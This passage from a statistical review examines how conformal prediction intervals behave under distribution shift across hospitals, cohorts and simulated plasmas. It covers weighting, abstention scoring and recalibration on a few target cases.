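Here g is the patient group. A averages the signed errors across hospitals for each group and takes the value for the worse group. D does the same with absolute errors, so D − A measures how much positive and negative errors cancel. B takes the value for the worse group at each hospital before averaging, so the worse group can differ between hospitals. If all patients in the opening example belong to one group, method 1 has A = 0 and D = 10, and method 2 has A = D = 3.

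The next table shows the change from pooled to within-hospital error. Each entry is the error with measurement groups minus the error with a single threshold, in percentage points, so a negative total means the error is lower with the groups. The table includes only eICU hospitals with patients in both groups, so its results differ slightly from those above.

| | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Neural network |
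|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in pooled error | −2.08 | −0.52 | −1.24 |
| Change from weighting | +0.30 | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Change from cancellation | +1.14 | +0.01 | +0.63 |
| Change from different worst groups | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Difference in within-hospital error (B) | −0.72 | +0.20 | −0.07 |

Weighting accounts for the whole XGBoost reversal. Cancellation accounts for most of the advantage that logistic regression loses, but only a little over half of what the neural network loses.

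The XGBoost covariances are almost the same for the two methods. For patients without the measurement, pooling raised the signed error by 1.4 points with a single threshold and by 1.5 points with measurement groups. Nearly equal increases can still change the comparison, because the methods are compared on absolute error. Suppose coverage, weighted by hospital size, is 91% with a single threshold and 89% with measurement groups, so both are 1 point from the 90% target. If pooling adds 1.4 points to each, they become 92.4% and 90.4%, and the measurement groups appear to be 2 points better.

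The reversal may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the XGBoost increase of 0.23 points runs from −0.02 to 0.47. After adjustment for six comparisons, none of the three within-hospital differences in eICU is distinguishable from zero.

Sampling noise in small groups also hides real improvements. In a group of 100 patients, reducing a true error of 2 points to zero would lower the expected observed error only from 2.9 to 2.4 points, so some of the cancellation in the table is probably noise. Of the 342 combinations of test hospital and group across the ten assignments, 22 had fewer than 40 patients.

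You and colleagues also constructed a population in which such conflicts occur without noise. Separate thresholds for two groups give each group exactly 90% coverage across two hospitals of equal size. But the first hospital has 80% coverage in one group and 100% in the other, and the second has the reverse. If the first hospital instead treats 80% of the patients, a single threshold has the lower pooled error (5.2 points against 6.0), while separate thresholds have the lower within-hospital error (10.0 against 10.8).

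### Sets that rarely contain death

Overall coverage can also hide differences between outcomes. With measurement groups, the XGBoost sets for eICU covered 89.5% of patients overall, including 97% of the survivors but only 16% of the patients who died. About 94% of patients received a set with only survival, 2% a set with only death and 5% an empty set. The empty sets brought the average size below 1, to 0.95 outcomes, so the sets look very sharp if judged by size alone.

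This is possible because few patients die. If C is overall coverage and μ the share of patients who die, the lowest possible coverage among deaths is

$$1-\frac{1-C}{\mu}$$

or zero if that is negative. Mortality in the eICU test sets was between 8% and 11%, so 90% overall coverage guarantees almost nothing for the patients who die. As in the weather example, uneven coverage across outcomes doesn't prove that the predicted risks are wrong, but it does make the sets a poor warning of death.

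Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by 4 and recalibrating raised coverage of deaths to 59%, while overall coverage stayed near 90%. The ranking of patients by risk didn't change. Using separate thresholds for the two outcomes raised coverage of deaths to 90%, but the prediction sets for 25% of patients then contained both outcomes. These sets still missed every death in the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk. Setting thresholds by both outcome and risk covered 92% of those deaths, but 64% of all patients then had sets containing both outcomes.

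### Intervals for a mean and for an individual stay

Coverage may be very low because the wrong kind of interval was used. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026) predicted length of stay from 61,538 records at 3,793 US hospitals. They compared three kinds of 95% interval, including one from a hybrid method that multiplies a Bayesian model's standard deviation for each patient by a constant from conformal calibration.

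| Method | Coverage | Mean width (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 14.1% | 0.75 |
| Split conformal | 95.0% | 16.32 |
| Hybrid | 94.3% | 15.99 |

The Bayesian intervals are narrow because they leave out the differences between individual patients. Let s be the uncertainty about the average stay of patients with given characteristics, and σ the standard deviation of individual stays around that average. The two 95% intervals are

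$$\text{average stay: }\hat y\pm1.96\,s\qquad\qquad\text{individual stay: }\hat y\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

More data reduce s towards zero but leave σ unchanged. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues say their standard deviation is for individual stays, but it averages only 0.19 days, while the model's RMSE is 6.4 days. A standard deviation of 0.19 days gives a 95% interval 2 × 1.96 × 0.19 = 0.74 days wide, which matches the table. These intervals are for an average stay, so we should not expect them to contain 95% of individual stays. The ensemble that covered 63% of outcomes in Kompa and colleagues' tests had the same fault.

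With σ at about 6.4 days, the Bayesian intervals for individual stays would be 25 days wide. The conformal intervals reached 95% coverage with a width of 16 days, so the Bayesian ones would probably cover more than 95% of stays.

Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that intervals from even well-calibrated Bayesian uncertainties cover too few outcomes without a conformal step, but they did not test intervals based on the calibrated values. Their calibration raised the average standard deviation from 0.19 to 2.71 days, which would give intervals 10.6 days wide.

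Some of the published figures also conflict. The overall Bayesian coverage is given as 14.1%, but coverage is 38% to 41% in each of the four US regions. Those regions together contain all the patients, so the overall figure should be about 39%.

The study doesn't test new hospitals either. The five folds balance short and long stays but don't keep each hospital's patients in the same fold. Since 2012, AHRQ, the US agency that publishes the database, has sampled individual discharges from all participating hospitals (*Introduction to the HCUP National Inpatient Sample (NIS), 2012*, 2014). The study has about 16 records per hospital and uses 64% of all records for training, so a typical test patient's hospital has about ten other patients in the training data. Under these conditions, one would expect conformal coverage of 95%.

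The 81-point difference in coverage could be smaller in a comparison at new hospitals that used Bayesian intervals for individual stays, because Bayesian coverage would rise and conformal coverage might fall.

Some datasets cannot be split by hospital. In *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, Hong (2026) predicted cancer survival from microscope slides, but the main data had no hospital field. Hong could keep all of a patient's slides in the same split, but could not do the same for all of a hospital's patients.

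### Sepsis cohorts held out one at a time

In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) used gene activity in the blood to predict deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their four cohorts came from separate studies and contained 479, 371, 51 and 35 patients. They trained and calibrated on three cohorts and tested on the fourth, with a nominal coverage of 90%.

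One logistic regression used the activity of 7,660 genes, another used 50 pathway scores, and a third used both. Each pathway score summarises a group of genes with related functions. The table gives averages over the four cohorts.

| Inputs | AUROC | Coverage | Average absolute coverage error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.548 | 56.4% | 36.6 |
| Pathways | 0.563 | 91.0% | 2.6 |
| Both | 0.549 | 56.4% | 36.7 |

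The three models ranked patients about equally well, but their coverage differed by 35 percentage points. AUROC did not reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. The models with gene inputs were also badly overconfident. Their Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was about 0.58, whereas predicting a 50% risk for every patient would have scored 0.25.

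The gene model's coverage is 33.6 points too low on average, but its average absolute coverage error is 36.6 points. Coverage must therefore have exceeded 90% in at least one cohort, partly offsetting the shortfalls elsewhere. If there was only one such cohort, its coverage was 96% and the other three averaged 43%.

The pathway model's error of 2.6 points is close to the 2.4 points that a perfectly calibrated method would average by chance in cohorts of these sizes. But its prediction sets can't be very informative. All three models rank patients only slightly better than guessing, and predicting survival for everyone would cover 74% of them, so the pathway model must often include both outcomes to reach 91% coverage.

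When Shukla and colleagues calibrated on patients from the held-out cohort, coverage came close to 90% for all three sets of inputs. This supports their conclusion that differences between cohorts caused the low coverage, but it doesn't show whether those differences were in the patients, the laboratory equipment or the relation between genes and death.

### Hospitals as the units of replication

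Patients at one hospital share its laboratory, its records system and its staff, so their prediction errors tend to be similar. A thousand more patients from the same hospital say little about the next hospital. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the factor by which such similarity increases the variance of an estimate. For G hospitals with M patients each and a correlation ρ between misses at the same hospital, the standard error of coverage c is

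$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{GM}\,\bigl(1+(M-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

At 90% coverage, even a ρ of 0.01 means that hospitals' true coverage varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Standard error, ignoring hospitals (points) | Standard error, allowing for hospitals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

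Including ten times as many patients from the same 20 hospitals barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 20,000 patients over 200 hospitals more than halves it.

Resampling can account for this if it draws whole hospitals. For the pooled eICU comparison, You and colleagues repeated these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 76 hospitals at random from the 76 test hospitals, with replacement. Some appear several times and others not at all.
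2. Count all of a hospital's patients as many times as the hospital was drawn. Use the same counts for both methods and in every assignment that tests the hospital.
3. Recalculate each method's pooled error in each assignment, and average the differences between the methods.

The spread of these averages indicates the uncertainty. Using the same hospitals for both methods removes variation that affects the two equally. Resampling the ten assignments would be wrong because they share hospitals and so are not independent. The models and thresholds stay fixed, so the intervals don't include the variation from training or calibrating at other hospitals.

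This procedure needs enough hospitals. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found that standard tests can reject a true hypothesis too often when there are only 5 to 30 clusters (here, hospitals). In their simulations, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% could have an actual rate of 10%.

The MIMIC-IV intervals are calculated from six units, and You and colleagues present them only as a sensitivity check. With six values, a simple bootstrap interval for a mean is about 30% narrower than the usual t interval. A test that counts only how many units improved could not give a p-value below 0.03, even if all six improved, and adjusting for the study's six comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.008.

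All six units also belong to one hospital, so they provide no information about variation between hospitals. Even six separate hospitals would reveal little about the worst cases, because a seventh from the same population would have a 1 in 7 chance of lower coverage than any of the six. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) explains a guideline that therefore covers variation in performance between clusters as well as overall performance.

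## Using data from the new setting to correct intervals

A hospital that adopts another hospital's model has its current patients' admission records on the first day and its first recorded lengths of stay within weeks. Both can help correct the model's intervals, but in different ways.

### Three levels of access to the target

| Access | What the hospital has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | The other hospital's patients | Tune the model, calibrate on source errors, refuse unfamiliar cases |
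| Unlabelled target inputs | Also its own admission records | Weight the source patients to resemble its own |
| Target outcomes | Also some recorded stays | Recalibrate the intervals or refit part of the model |

Methods with different access to data from the new setting should not be ranked together unless the table shows that difference. In a fusion study described below, ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.3% of cases after a change in the plasma's shape. Intervals recalibrated on 30 cases of the new shape covered 90.3% on average. The model and the type of interval were the same, so the 5-point difference comes from the 30 extra simulations. If a ranking omitted the extra data, readers would credit the difference to the method, and recalibration would appear to be the best choice even for users who have no outcomes from the new setting. A fair table groups methods by the data they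 can access or gives every method the same data from the new setting.

It is easy to miss that some methods in a comparison had access to more data than others. In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, 11 of the 12 methods used only source data. The other, weighted conformalised quantile regression (weighted CQR), also used the inputs of the whole test set, but not the outcomes. A hospital that makes a prediction for each patient on arrival doesn't yet have later patients' records, so to use weighted CQR it would need an earlier batch of records.

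### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that are more common in the target population than in the source. In the earlier example of split conformal prediction, the errors of nine calibration patients gave a margin of 3.0 days for 80% intervals. Suppose that three of these patients, with errors of 1.9, 3.0 and 4.2 days, are 75 or older. This age group makes up a third of the source population and two-thirds of the target population.

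The weight is the density ratio, the target density q of a patient's inputs divided by the source density p:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 for younger patients and (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 for older ones.

To see why these are the right weights, imagine a list of ten patients, the nine calibration patients and a new one, that doesn't show which patient is new. If it is patient i, the joint density of the ten patients' inputs is

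$$q(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j)=w(x_i)\prod_{j}p(x_j)$$

The product on the right is the same whichever patient is new. Under covariate shift, the density of the stays given the inputs is also the same. The probability that patient i is the new one is therefore $w(x_i)/\sum_j w(x_j)$. Without shift, every weight is 1 and each patient has a probability of 1 in 10, as in the ordinary argument about ranks. Here, each older patient is four times as likely to be the new one as each younger patient.

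The margin is the smallest error at which the cumulative share of the weights reaches the nominal level. Since the new patient's error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite, which can only widen the interval. If the new patient is older, the weights add up to 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11.

| Error (days) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | New patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
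| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cumulative share | 5% | 9% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 41% | 45% | 64% | 82% | 100% |

The old margin of 3.0 days reaches only 64%, so the 80% margin rises to 4.2 days.

A 90% interval must cover 90% of the total weight, but the nine errors together hold only 82%, so no finite margin is enough and the interval is infinite. If the new patient is younger, the weights add up to 9.5, the nine errors hold 95% of the total, and a margin of 4.2 days is enough. In general, the interval is infinite when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, which at the 90% level means that its weight is more than a ninth of the calibration cases' combined weight. Returning an infinite interval amounts to abstaining from prediction.

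Unequal weights also make the margin less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{9^2}{6\times0.25+3\times4}=6$$

*Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) interprets the effective sample size as the number of equally weighted calibration points that would give the same precision. The nine patients give about as much precision as six equally weighted patients would.

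Effective sample size measures only how uneven the calibration weights are. If all nine calibration patients had a weight of 0.01 and the new patient had a weight of 50, the effective sample size would still be nine, but the interval would be infinite because none of the nine resembles the new patient.

### What the guarantee assumes

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage is at least the nominal level under these assumptions:

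- The cases are independent, and the shift is a pure covariate shift.
- Every kind of case that occurs in the target can also occur in the source.
- The analyst knows the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and an infinite interval counts as covering the outcome. There is no matching upper limit on coverage, because a single large weight can make the intervals far too wide.

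Analysts usually have to estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that a case comes from the target, its weight is the odds $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, so a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4.

One test of weighted conformal intervals used 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and a nominal coverage of 90%. The test cases were resampled with known probabilities to create a covariate shift, and the results were averaged over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Exact weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated by logistic regression or a random forest raised it to 91.0%.

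Coverage varied more between splits for weighted intervals than for ordinary intervals without shift. When ordinary intervals used only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size under weighting, their coverage varied about as much, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. The test was favourable to estimated weights because it had few inputs and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the artificial shift.

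### Estimated and large weights

If the weights are wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong population. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) describes a bound by Lei and Candès, under which the loss of coverage is at most the distance between the actual target distribution and the one that the weights imply. If the hospital's weights imply that half of its patients are older, but the true share is two-thirds, coverage could be up to 17 percentage points below nominal. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the bound allows for the worst possible pattern of errors.

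Estimating the ratio is hardest when there are many inputs, as with images. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid it by learning a margin that varies with the inputs. Their method needs to know how close a candidate function h is to the true ratio w. The average squared distance over the source is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{source}}\!\left[(h-w)^2\right]=\mathbb E_{\text{source}}[h^2]-2\,\mathbb E_{\text{target}}[h]+\text{constant}$$

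because averaging w·h over the source gives the same result as averaging h over the target. Both averages on the right can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. The method reaches nominal coverage up to an error term that the analyst can control, and it did better than existing methods on crime data and on microscope images.

Even when the ratio is known, weighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, show that m calibration cases are worth about $m/(1+\chi^2)$, where $1+\chi^2$ is the average of w² over the source. In the hospital example this average is 1.5, so the 9 calibration cases are worth about 6, as before. They also construct an example in which no other way of setting the margin can do better by more than a constant factor. There, the target contains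 only one kind of case, which makes up a fraction $1/(1+\chi^2)$ of the source. The other calibration cases contain no information about the target, so no method could use them.

A large maximum weight can have little effect on coverage. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source but about 1% of the target. Its members have a weight of 21, so with older bounds the calibration set would count as 21 times smaller. But $1+\chi^2$ is only 1.2, and even if the intervals missed everyone in the subgroup, coverage would fall by only about 1 percentage point.

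Very uneven weights can make $1+\chi^2$ infinite. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the error in the weighted distribution shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt m$ exactly when $1+\chi^2$ is finite. If one input follows N(0, 1) in the source and N(0, σ²) in the target, $1+\chi^2$ is finite only if σ² is below 2, even though both distributions cover every value. With σ² = 3, and under a further condition on the errors of extreme cases, the error shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. The effective sample size may not show this problem, because it is finite in every sample and can look adequate until a case with an enormous weight appears.

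One remedy is to cap the weights. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) notes that this raises the effective sample size but can bias coverage. In the hospital example, capping the older patients' weight at 1 raises the effective sample size from 6 to 8. But the capped weights imply that half of the target's patients are older, the same mistake that produced the 17-point bound.

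### Weighting in a pre-registered fusion study

The hot gas, or plasma, in a fusion device can become unstable at its edge. Physics codes take minutes to hours to calculate how fast an instability would grow, while neural networks can predict the growth rate in milliseconds. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested 90% conformal intervals around such predictions. The main dataset has 38,879 simulated plasmas similar to those in the JET device. Vakhshouri recorded the hypotheses and the criteria for passing before seeing any results.

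The shift variable was triangularity, which describes how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. For the hard shift, the source was the 70% of plasmas with the lowest triangularity and the target was the rest. For the mild shift, the test set contained more plasmas with high triangularity but still overlapped with the source.

| Shift | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, weighted | Infinite intervals, weighted |
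|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.0% | 91.1% | 7.7% |
| Hard | 85.3% | – | 99.7% |

Vakhshouri calls the result under mild shift a weak pass. The result doesn't show that weighting improved the finite intervals. If the 91.1% counts infinite intervals as covering the outcome, the finite ones had 90.4% coverage. The ordinary intervals' coverage on the same cases could be anywhere from 88.1% to 96.4%, depending on how many of the 7.7% of cases with infinite weighted intervals they covered.

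Under hard shift, the weighted method gave almost no usable intervals, although the ordinary intervals still covered 85.3% of true values. Vakhshouri had predicted coverage below 85%. An infinite interval therefore means that the source data has no comparable cases, but the model's prediction may still be good.

A less drastic form of abstention worked better here. Vakhshouri set two alarms using source data only. One goes off when the five networks disagree, and the other when the inputs are far from the training data. Together they sent 22.7% of the hard-shift cases to the physics code, and the ordinary intervals covered 92.5% of the rest. This analysis was not pre-registered, and the alarms don't guarantee coverage.

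### Weighting on the engineering datasets

Lawal and colleagues' weighted method had a nominal coverage of 95%. The table gives its results on all seven datasets, with coverage calculated only from cases that received a finite interval.

| Dataset | Overlapping shift: effective sample size | Abstention | Coverage | Hard shift: effective sample size | Abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
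| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under the overlapping shift, abstention was common only on the three datasets with an effective sample size below 40. Under hard shift, abstention averaged 85%, and effective sample size predicted it poorly. On Naval, for example, the effective sample size was 86, but every interval was infinite.

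The high coverage on the turbofan and air-quality data is encouraging but not guaranteed. Both datasets involve conditional shift, which weighting the inputs can't correct.

Lawal and colleagues repeated the overlapping shift with exact weights on six datasets to find out whether poor weight estimates had caused the abstentions. Their rule for assigning cases makes the exact weight proportional to $e^{1.5z}$, where z is the standardised shift variable, so a case one standard deviation above the mean counts about 20 times as much as one the same distance below. The method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights. Coverage on the answered cases was 94% with exact weights and 95% with estimated weights. Better estimates would therefore not have reduced abstention. On the concrete data, the exact weights were more uneven than the estimated ones and gave an effective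 sample size of 28 instead of 38.

### How to score infinite intervals

A single infinite interval makes both the mean width and the mean interval score infinite. Dropping infinite intervals makes a method look better if it abstains, by returning an infinite interval, on the hardest cases. Counting them as covering the outcome rewards abstention directly. In the following invented example, a weighted method abstains on 400 of 1,000 patients.

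| | Answered by the weighted method (600) | Not answered (400) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted method | 570 covered (95%) | Infinite | 97% if infinite intervals count |
| Ordinary method | 576 covered (96%) | 324 covered (81%) | 90% |

The ordinary method covers more of the 600 patients that both methods answer, although comparing its 90% coverage with the weighted method's 95% suggests the opposite. The ordinary method covers 81% of the other patients, which shows that the weighted method abstained on harder cases. A useful report therefore gives the abstention rate, the coverage on answered cases, and the other method's coverage and interval width on those same cases.

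In Lawal and colleagues' comparison under the overlapping shift, unweighted CQR covered 91% of all cases on the six datasets, while weighted CQR covered 95% of the cases it answered. Some of the 4-point difference may come from weighted CQR skipping difficult cases.

When abstention is common, the guarantee is a poor guide to coverage on the answered cases, just as 90% overall coverage was a poor guide to coverage among the intensive-care patients who died. At a nominal level of 90%, a method that abstains on 40% of cases can meet the guarantee with coverage as low as 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 83% on the others. On the concrete data under hard shift, weighted CQR answered only 3% of cases and covered 67% of those. Its overall coverage was still 99%, above the nominal 95%, because the infinite intervals counted as covering the outcome.

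Averages over datasets also need careful interpretation. Lawal and colleagues report average coverage of 88% on answered cases under hard shift. This average gives equal weight to the four datasets with any answers, although the concrete dataset had only about eight answered cases per run and the turbofan dataset had more than a thousand. Weighted by the number of answers, coverage would be about 96%.

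If the user knows what happens after an abstention, the evaluation can assign it a penalty. Vakhshouri could count the time needed to run the physics code. A hospital could use a wide default interval, such as 0 to 60 days, whenever the model abstains, and calculate the interval score for all patients. It should choose the default before seeing the results, because a narrower default makes the penalty for abstaining look smaller.

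### Recalibrating on a few target cases

If the hospital has outcomes for some of its own patients, it can use them for split conformal prediction. Neither kind of shift then reduces coverage, provided that later patients resemble those used for recalibration. In the sepsis study, calibrating on the held-out cohort brought coverage close to 90%.

Vakhshouri tested this on the high-triangularity plasmas by drawing the recalibration cases at random 200 times. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the coverage that 5% of draws should fall below. For m exchangeable cases, the coverage of a margin equal to the k-th smallest error follows a beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k.

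| Recalibration cases | Mean coverage | Half-width of the interval | Calculated coverage, worst 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 | Below 74% |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 | Below 80% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 | Below 85% |

With ten cases, the margin is the largest of the ten errors, so the intervals are wide. With thirty, the width halves, and another 70 hardly change it. Without shift, the half-width was 0.016.

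The mean coverage doesn't show how much a single user's result can vary. Vakhshouri reports 82% coverage for the worst 5% of draws with 30 cases, close to the calculated figure. By the same calculation, about one draw in six would give coverage below the 85.3% that the intervals had without recalibration. A study that reports only one draw could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about whether recalibration helps.

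The cases used for recalibration also have to be a random sample from the target distribution. In a further test, Vakhshouri selected new plasmas to simulate for further training, mainly those on which the networks' predictions differed most, and set the interval width using a separate random sample of 30 plasmas. Errors on the selected plasmas would not have been exchangeable with errors on the rest. If they were unusually large, using them to set the width would have made the intervals too wide.

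### Brain charts at new scanning sites

A few outcomes from the new setting can also correct the predictive distribution itself. *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (Sharma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) models how the thickness of the brain's outer layer varies among healthy people. Its training data came from 21,351 people at 216 sites. Measurements differ between scanners, so predictions for a new site may be systematically too high or too low.

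For each of 68 brain regions, the model predicts a distribution of thickness with four parameters: location, scale, skewness and tail weight. Sharma and colleagues adapted the model to six new sites by adjusting only the constant term of each parameter, using a small sample of healthy people of different ages. They measured the improvement by the log-score, which here is the average log density of the observed thickness. This is the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

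Adjusting the model with data from 20 people improved the log-score at five of the six sites, by 1.0% to 12.3%. Using 100 people improved it at all six, by 1.7% to 15.7%. Over 50 draws per site, samples of 20 improved the score 84% of the time. Adjusting with samples of five could make the model worse than leaving it unadjusted.

Adjusting fewer parameters worked better with small samples. With 20 people, changing only the location parameter gave a median improvement of 6.0%, compared with 3.6% for changing all four parameters. With 100 people, the improvements were 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. The sites differed mainly in the location parameter, so with 20 people, adjusting the other three added more error through noise than it removed.

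These percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies because, like the NLL itself, they depend on the unit of measurement. Absolute differences in NLL would not depend on the unit.

The standardised errors give a rough idea of how much coverage improved, which the log-score also doesn't show. Before adjustment, their average at the worst site was −0.89. After adjustment with 20 people, it was within 0.34 of zero at every site. If these errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, 90% intervals would have covered 77% of people at the worst site before adjustment and at least 88% at every site afterwards.

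### Keeping recalibration cases out of the test

Cases used to recalibrate the intervals can't also be used to test them, because the method has already fitted the intervals to those cases. At a 90% level, intervals recalibrated on ten cases cover all ten, however poorly they cover new cases. Intervals recalibrated on 30 cases cover at least 28 of them, or 93%. A small test set that included the recalibration cases would therefore overstate coverage.

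Sharma and colleagues scored each adjusted model only on people they had not used for the adjustment. In their Alzheimer's analysis, they excluded the 170 healthy people used for calibration from the group whose later decline they tried to predict. If patients have several records each, all the records of any patient used for recalibration have to be excluded from the test set.

The test set should also stay the same as the number of recalibration cases grows. If a site has 120 patients and each test uses all the remaining patients, recalibration on 20 is tested on 100, while recalibration on 100 is tested on 20. The second result is noisier and comes from a different set of patients. For the test in which the networks selected new plasmas, Vakhshouri set aside a fixed 40% of the high-triangularity cases and drew all training and recalibration cases from the rest. Methods that use no target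 outcomes should be scored on the same held-out cases.
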